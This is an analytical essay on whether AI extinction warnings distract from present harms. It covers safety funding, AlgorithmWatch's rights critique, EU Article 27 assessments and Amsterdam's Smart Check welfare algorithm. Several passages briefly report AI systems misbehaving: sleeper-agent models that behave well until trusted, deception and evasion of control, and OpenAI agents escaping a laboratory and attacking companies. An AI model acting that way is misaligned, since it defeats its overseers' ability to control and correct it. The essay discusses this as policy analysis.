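In the University of Zurich news article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. That claim is more careful than the article's title. The participants read five headlines and then answered questions. Years of front-page coverage, or a warning from someone they trust, could affect people differently.

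Participants could also rate themselves as very worried about every risk, while a legislator with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi included a ranking task in their wider study, and asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development. Those questions are closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

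Newspapers also have to choose what to cover. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a welfare system that wrongly accuses people of fraud, and readers who never hear about the scandal can't worry about it. The experiments measured only how readers respond after an editor has made that choice. They also took place more than two years before the resignation at Anthropic alarmed the public in September 2026.

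*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly limits what it concludes from the Zurich result. It treats the result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect institutions, funding, expertise and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms.

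### What politicians and companies make rules about

Politicians have made the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords described apocalyptic fears as exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The immediate security problems were cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article argues that neither this list nor the talk of extinction properly captures what AI may do to poorer countries.

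The rules AI companies set for themselves show a clearer imbalance. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that define the model capabilities at which the company must add safeguards or stop. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for racial discrimination, even if a model systematically disadvantaged Black users in housing or employment. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

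This shows which harms most companies chose to cover, but not that they left out discrimination because they were concerned about catastrophe. Without that concern, they might have published no thresholds. A better test would be whether companies had promised to deal with discrimination and then dropped or weakened those promises as they wrote their catastrophe rules.

Some advocates do say openly that extinction should come first. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who responded to a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once we are all extinct, the other issues cease to matter. That is true, but it doesn't help decide how to divide a budget. Extinction would make every other problem irrelevant, including other causes of extinction, so the division should still depend on how probable each danger is and how much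 it would cost to reduce.

### What safety researchers write about

For their main evidence, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 research papers that ten major conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The number of AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while the number of AI ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213.

The conferences also grew, so shares are more informative than counts. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, and ethics from 4.6% to 6.0%. Together they rose from about 5% to 12%, so safety's larger share came from the rest of machine learning, not from ethics. Ethics lost its lead, though, and at the general machine learning and language conferences it is now well behind, with 4.2% of papers to safety's 6.4%. Ethics might still have grown more if safety had not become so popular.

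The contents of the safety papers are more surprising. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 of them over the six years:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study human participants | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 37% of the safety papers describe no harm. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

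These figures show that most of the field's conference papers are ordinary engineering, which doesn't fit some critics' picture of a field obsessed with the apocalypse. A researcher who measures how often trick questions work on a chatbot isn't obviously neglecting the present for the far future. The figures also weaken the case of defenders who say the field protects humanity. If the danger is as great as they believe, 28 papers in six years is very few, and the field's engineers seldom say whom their work would protect.

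The count of 28 probably understates interest in catastrophe. It leaves out 113 papers on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It may also miss interpretability papers, because many researchers study interpretability in the hope of detecting a scheming model but may not say so in their abstracts. Silva and Oduro also excluded workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities.

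Their definitions explain some of the gap between the fields. They counted a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, so safety papers were bound to mention people less often. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the vocabulary each paper used for racial harm, regardless of field. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe the harm. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract.

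Developers train models and filters to remove toxic language, which is a standard safety measure. Several studies found that such filters harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers published these findings as ethics research, so an engineer who reads only safety papers could miss a harm that safety work causes. This could happen even if talk of extinction distracted no one, because safety and ethics researchers rarely read each other's work or collaborate.

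Roytburg and Miller found only thin links between safety and ethics researchers, with 5% of the papers in their sample accounting for more than 85% of the connections. Because so few people work in both fields, safety is unlikely to have grown mainly by recruiting established ethics researchers. It could still attract students who would otherwise have gone into ethics, but neither study tracked people's careers closely enough to find out.

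### Where the money goes

The most direct version of the argument is about money, since a donor can spend each dollar only once. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of its total giving. Longterm Wiki (2026) traces this claim to a LessWrong post, and an automated check could not confirm it.

Whether or not the figure was accurate, it is now badly out of date. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the old eight-year estimate.

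Other donors are giving more too. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026. Those totals are rough because many entries are estimates and some money appears twice when one fund gives to another. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Work on present harms has far less money. The largest new source is Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations. It plans to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its first grants totalled $18 million, including $500,000 each to nine organisations, among them Gebru's institute DAIR (Causeartist, *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*, 2026). In September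 2026 it invited applications for another $10 million (Humanity AI, 2026). Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant that summer was $160 million, for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

European groups have even less to share. The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in new funding in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch is among those that complain about where the resources go.

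Neither side has complete spending figures, and the categories overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's spending, which Manifund counts as AI safety, includes work on how AI affects young people. Humanity AI funds projects in education and the arts, some of which have little to do with preventing harm. Both totals leave out university and government grants. Still, these gaps would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

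### Whether one side took the other's money

The large gap between funding for AI safety and AI ethics is not evidence that money moved from ethics to safety. Humanity AI gets its money from foundations such as Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, while Coefficient Giving depends mainly on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The published figures don't show any major donor leaving AI ethics for AI safety, and Humanity AI began while AI safety funding was growing fastest.

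Coefficient Giving also increased its spending on other causes while expanding its AI safety work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than half that year, and Manifund puts the total at over $1 billion. Since the AI safety portfolio grew by $183 million, spending on everything else must have risen by at least $150 million. The organisation says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026.

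Groups that work on present harms can lose funding for reasons unrelated to extinction warnings. In Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump*, digital rights advocates blame their funding problems on changing government priorities, as support moves towards short-term geopolitical concerns and away from gender rights, climate change and social justice.

People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries and compete for the best researchers. A young computer scientist offered both a well-paid alignment job and a short contract to audit welfare software might well choose the alignment job. If enough people did so, AI safety could weaken AI ethics without diverting any of its funding, though nobody seems to have measured this.

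Critics have a stronger argument about money if they drop the claim that someone took it from AI ethics. In Thornley's example, $1 billion spent on bed nets would save about 250,000 lives. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria nets, but the next billion could still go to either nets or AI safety. A critic who thinks it should go to bed nets or AI ethics needs to show that those uses would do more good or that we have a stronger obligation to fund them, not that anyone has been distracted.

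### Which versions survive

The evidence is strongest against the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. It also counts against the claims that safety research has pushed ethics out of the major conferences and that donors funded it by giving less to other causes.

The claim about institutions remains untested. Testing it would address the critics' real worry more directly than another survey of the public. Researchers could give officials and foundation staff a fixed budget, and editors a page to fill, show some of them extinction warnings first, and see what they cut. They could also compare how regulators assigned their staff before and after the alarm of September 2026, or ask new researchers which jobs they turned down.

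Even if the results were clear, people would still disagree about what counts as a "distraction". Suppose a ministry has ten AI specialists and moves three of them from fixing faulty welfare software to preventing engineered pandemics. This takes effort away from a present harm, and people wrongly flagged for fraud by the software will wait longer for help. Whether the move is a mistake depends on how likely such a pandemic is and how much three people could do to prevent it.

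## AlgorithmWatch's rights-based alternative

The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch thinks AI policy should start with people such as those whom welfare software wrongly flags for fraud, who have rights as well as interests. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why in its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that AI poses long-term risks, that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to the forecasts and calculations that longtermists have added to this concern. By "longtermism" they mean the view that far-future effects should dominate our decisions. This is close to strong longtermism, so some of their criticisms don't apply to people who hold a milder view.

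### Determinism, false precision and neutrality

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows a fixed path whatever people decide. Loi and colleagues find it in Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that several strong trends would have to stop for business as usual to continue. Once people take AGI for granted, they ask how to align it with human values instead of asking which AI systems citizens want, or who should build them and under what constraints. They may also overlook the harm done in developing AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of grand challenges includes autocracy, new weapons and a race for resources in space, but not the environmental damage from data centres.

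This is a fair criticism of anyone who tells legislators that all they can do about superintelligence is prepare for it. But the paper's example of pessimistic determinism is Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a shutdown of AI development, and someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have no reason to demand a shutdown. People can also plan for AGI without believing it is inevitable.

The charge of false precision is partly the common objection that AI risk estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies. Loi and colleagues add that forecasters may neglect dangers that are hard to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, weak democracies could fail to cooperate, and without cooperation, countries could fail to stop an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI misalignment.

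They admit that measuring how common this bias is would require empirical research. But "about as plausible" is already a judgement of probability. If each of the three links has a 30% chance of holding, violations lead to collapse 2.7% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, they do so only 0.1% of the time. The warning is still useful, and MacAskill's work on AI-assisted coups suggests that some longtermists already take this kind of danger seriously.

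The charge of false neutrality is the most important of the three. The calculation behind a policy of preventing extinction gives most weight to what is easy to count, and dignity and justice are hard to count. The policy still looks neutral because extinction is bad on almost every moral view.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the accusations pushed some families into poverty. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by half a billionth of one percentage point would do more good than preventing all of these accusations, even if each were as bad as a death, which surely overstates the harm.

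Loi and colleagues think such priorities suit AI companies. They argue that if superintelligence stays under control, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. This overlooks that many people who fear extinction ask for a pause or a ban, which would cost investors money immediately. The paper has firmer evidence of political access. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the fellowship gave Katz access to an important legislator, but not that he changed any law.

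### Why some people refuse to add

Many philosophers treat a right as a limit on what others may do to a person. Robert Nozick, whom Loi and colleagues cite, called such limits "side-constraints". If a family has a right not to face a false accusation, officials may not knowingly accuse it falsely, even to spare two other families the same treatment. Someone who multiplies the badness of an accusation by the number of families is no longer treating the right as a limit.

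A different objection to adding applies even when nobody breaks a constraint. On this view, we should compare people's claims one at a time and help those with the strongest, however many weaker claims are on the other side. Thornley's donor had to choose between bed nets that would save 250,000 lives and alignment work with a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the nets protect 250 million people. The nets would then lower each person's risk of dying by one in a thousand, while the alignment work would lower everyone's by one in 100,000. The people who need nets have a claim a hundred times stronger, so the donor should buy nets. Including trillions of future people would make no difference, because none of them has a stronger claim either.

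Taken strictly, this view has the terrible implication that a government would have to save one person from certain death rather than ten million people who each face a 99% chance of dying. Many of its defenders therefore let the number of people count when the claims are similar in strength, but they must then specify how similar the claims have to be.

### Whether expected value must always win

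Loi and colleagues argue that the long-term and near-term approaches conflict because one is "designed to override the other". In their view, longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up expected value.

This is too strong, because a person can use expected value to rank outcomes without basing every decision on it. Thornley explains that Greaves and MacAskill's own argument about what we ought to do doesn't cover actions that violate a serious moral constraint. A government that wanted to pay for AI safety by cutting off innocent families' benefits could not use that argument to justify it, however many future lives were at stake.

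An earlier version came close to what AlgorithmWatch fears. In *Staking our future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticised a "Stakes Principle" under which moral constraints tend to become insignificant when stakes are high. He also questioned whether we have a duty to improve the far future, even if doing so would be enormously valuable. Large policies change who meets whom and which children they have, so most people in a worse future would never have existed in a better one. That makes it hard to say whom we would have wronged by choosing the worse future.

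Loi and colleagues reject the newer version too, objecting in a note that it still treats people as bearers of value rather than as ends in themselves. That may be true, but a theory can give a poor account of why people matter and still forbid officials to violate their rights.

Constraints offer weaker protection if large enough stakes can override them, as many moral theories allow. The blog post *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls Greaves and MacAskill's principle "extremely modest" and mentions these moderate theories in support. Suppose a government may violate a right only to save at least a million lives. A one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth a million lives in expectation. If officials measure the stakes this way, they can override almost any right, and AlgorithmWatch's complaint is justified. Longtermists who want to prevent this must deny that such remote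 chances count towards the threshold.

The claim is also much stronger when applied to dividing a budget. A foundation that funds alignment instead of audits of welfare software violates nobody's rights, so no rights constraint stops a strong longtermist from giving nearly the whole budget to the future. More moderate longtermists have other reasons to limit that share. MacAskill accepts special obligations to people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley would limit government spending to what citizens are willing to pay for. Someone could also believe that future people have rights but that ours are more stringent. That belief conflicts with strong longtermism, but it allows giving the future considerable weight.

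Governments have less freedom than foundations to choose what they fund. A state that wrongly accuses a family owes that family a remedy, and funding something more valuable is no substitute.

### A rights assessment, step by step

AlgorithmWatch describes its alternative as rights-first, participatory and evidence-led. In investigations before elections in Germany and Switzerland, for example, it found that the safeguards on AI language models did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. It also develops tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whose rights an AI system may affect, and how, before using it.

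The European Union's 2024 AI Act will make some of these assessments compulsory. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and has separate rules for general-purpose models based on their capabilities. Its list of high-risk uses includes decisions about jobs, education and welfare. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 6*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess all the listed uses except those connected with critical infrastructure. Companies must also assess their use of AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

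According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment has six parts. A city that wanted to screen welfare applications would have to set out:

1. how the system fits into its procedures, such as when it scores an application and what staff do with the score;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which categories of people the system is likely to affect;
4. which specific harms those people may suffer, taking into account what the developer has disclosed;
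5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

The city must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, send the results to the national market surveillance authority, and update it when something changes. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. Article 27 does not require the city to consult the people affected, publish its findings or abandon a system that looks harmful, although other laws may.

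No public body has to comply yet. The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July as the date the regulation took effect. For the listed high-risk uses, including welfare, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

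The Omnibus also lets an organisation copy or refer to relevant parts of any data protection assessment it has already made. Organisations that use AI may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the Omnibus does not require them to look for bias.

The official reason for the delay was mainly that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and didn't publish the first standard until October 2026. The lack of standards is a better reason to postpone the rules for developers than to postpone Article 27. A city needs some information from the developer, but it can identify the people at risk and set up a complaints procedure without a technical standard.

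Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time.

Organisations could use that time to learn. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), an interview-based report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that many people who work with high-risk systems don't know how to assess or reduce the risks to rights systematically. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides such an assessment into five phases and credits AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi with an extensive contribution to its questionnaire.

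### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried something similar before any law required it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the story in June 2025. The city gave them the model's code and documents and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports their findings.

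In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to replace the caseworker's first check, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

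Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their knowledge. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, shows that the city also completed data protection and human rights assessments.

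The most determined opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After the council criticized it, staff reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

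The 3% figure matters because even a fairly accurate system makes many false accusations when fraud is rare. If 30 of 1,000 applicants are committing fraud, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 24 guilty people and 97 innocent ones, so about four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong. Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags should have been false, but the council's point about proportion still applies.

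The city went ahead and tested the model on recent applications in May 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But whether it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure of fairness.

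| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

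Closing that gap would widen the gap in how often the model's flags are wrong. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of non-Dutch applicants instead of 17.7%, and still correctly flagged 35.4%, then 27.9% of its non-Dutch flags would be wrong, compared with 39.6% of its Dutch flags. The difference would grow from about 6 percentage points to nearly 12. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, no adjustment can make an imperfect model fair on every measure. The true rate is uncertain here because it depends on investigators' judgement.

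The designers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. For instance, among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. The gap in wrongful flags between these groups nearly disappeared, but the model became less fair to parents. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

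From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra flags came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias.

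A pilot of this size can show a difference that is due to chance. Suppose the model assessed equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 200 people. A 22% difference would mean about 110 women and 90 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted around twelve more months to test and improve the model. That might have shown whether the difference was real, but more people would have gone through needless investigations in the meantime.

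In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on consultants. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on this bias and then postponed it several times.

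### What the city could count

Amsterdam could discover its mistake because the people harmed could be identified. An expert could reopen an application, show that the model had been wrong, and compare the errors across groups. People the model flagged could object and still receive their money. The city lost about half a million euros, but it found the problem before thousands of families were harmed, as they had been in the childcare scandal.

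The people affected had less power than the word "participatory" suggests. The council asked the city to stop the project twenty months before the city did, and the measured bias finally persuaded officials. Article 27 would not have given the council a veto. The measurements also did not settle what was fair, because somebody had to choose which errors to equalise. Officials made that choice long before most elected councillors had heard of the project. A rights assessment can also create an illusion of neutrality, so Loi and colleagues want assessments to include a statement of their limitations and involve a wide range of people.

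The six steps are much harder to apply to a model that might escape its developer's control. Unlike a city's welfare model, a general-purpose model has no single use to describe, and everyone may be at risk. There is no equivalent of the 3,400 past cases to learn from, and a complaints procedure is useless if nobody can correct the system any more. The danger may also come before anyone deploys the model, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke loose inside the company. The AI Act therefore addresses this problem through separate rules rather than Article 27. Since August 2025, these rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

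Even discrimination is difficult to prevent. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, observes that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Smart Check looked fair and accurate in its final tests, but was neither when the city used it on live applications. The city could then switch the model off, but nobody could safely discover such failures in a superintelligence by putting it to use.

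Rights might still justify strict precautions. Häggström's objection that a launch would endanger everyone without their consent fits a rights-based view, which need not accept longer average lives as a justification for that danger. This could be a stronger objection to an early launch than a calculation limited to people alive today, but AlgorithmWatch doesn't develop it. AlgorithmWatch promises "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" in its paper but says little about what they would be.

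The argument would also need a probability of harm. Drivers expose other people to a small risk of death every day, and few would say that this alone violates anyone's right to life. To decide whether a launch does, a court would have to know whether the risk is closer to one in five or one in a billion. Impact assessments can't establish this, and Loi and colleagues distrust the experts' estimates.

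## Planning for AI risk without forecasting superintelligence

A government that distrusts every estimate of the danger from superintelligence still has to decide what to do about AI, and two proposals would let it prepare for large-scale harm without relying on one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who think extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that society should get better at absorbing shocks of all kinds. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that ordinary harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe as final as a machine takeover. Both proposals would protect people alive today, so neither needs a calculation about the far future.

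### Why AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, meaning that it is like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. They distinguish four stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. A hospital needs years to change how its staff work, even though a laboratory may improve a model in weeks.

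Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who simply switched to electric power gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI also learns more slowly where its mistakes could hurt people. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero took only a few hours to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Some knowledge, such as whether a drug works, requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

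This is a good argument against inferring from an AI's exam score that a profession is about to disappear. But the comparison with electricity is limited because, unlike an electric motor, an AI that could do most office work could also help to reorganise the workplace.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to suffer a shock and keep working. They sort the measures into four groups:

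1. protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
2. building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government;
3. direct defences, including early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers;
4. spreading AI widely through competition and openly released models, with several regulators instead of one.

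They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whichever forecast is right. The fourth depends on their own forecast. They admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and change course if AI developed differently. Changing course would be difficult because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

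They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open models. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Relying on a few approved models would also create a single point of failure, much as worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

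Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss catastrophic misalignment, but they call it speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the paperclip maximiser scenario, because organisations test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" might take the order literally and steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

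That works against a machine that misunderstands its orders, but is less effective against Alexander's sleeper agents, which would behave well in every small job. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect developers to detect it by using other AI systems and examining a model's internal workings. If that fails, they rely on defences outside the model, such as secure computer networks.

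### The argument after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they thought humans were already close to the limit in both. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction about persuasion still holds on a strict reading, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. But the results make it hard to believe that humans are near the limit of persuasion.

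The economic forecast has held up better. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted in the spring of 2026 that growth and unemployment in the United States looked normal. But in November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend, and pointed to AI as a possible cause.

Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important clarification in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that slow adoption protects workers but doesn't protect anyone from attackers. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Safety therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals,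 power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

Thompson thinks extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release, is justified because AI tends to develop dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so such limits gain little time unless governments keep extending them. They also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example is a fair warning about how officials treat new technology, but wrongly allowing the release of a model that can design pathogens could kill millions of people, a far greater harm than helping some criminals talk in private, which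 was the risk of allowing encryption.

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By November there was some evidence of acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously did in two, and that AI help with coding caused about 80% of the speed-up. He is sceptical because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence while preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in its filing for that sale that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress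 due to AI.

None of this refutes the argument about adoption, which is compatible with methods improving at any speed, but it makes Narayanan's exception much more important than it seemed in 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the questions that need evidence. They also wrote that resilience "must become central", with alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences.

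The escape of AI agents from a laboratory at OpenAI is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they had expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But the companies that the agents attacked needed exactly the kind of defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### How ordinary harms could add up

Kasirzadeh calls the usual scenario "decisive", because a single superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one overwhelming event. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change similarly results from many emissions that are each trivial on their own.

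*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI could contribute to existential risk without becoming generally intelligent. It uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to build or use worse weapons. The paper suggests that AI could also be a risk factor by setting states against each other, giving companies and governments more power over the public, and making information less reliable.

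However, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen kept the reasoning of the long-term framing and thought that even very unlikely existential catastrophes were worth preventing. Anyone who rejects fanaticism should therefore want to know how likely the pathways to catastrophe they describe are.

### One chain, link by link

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with an imaginary world in 2040, where AI assistants help to run homes, cities and companies.

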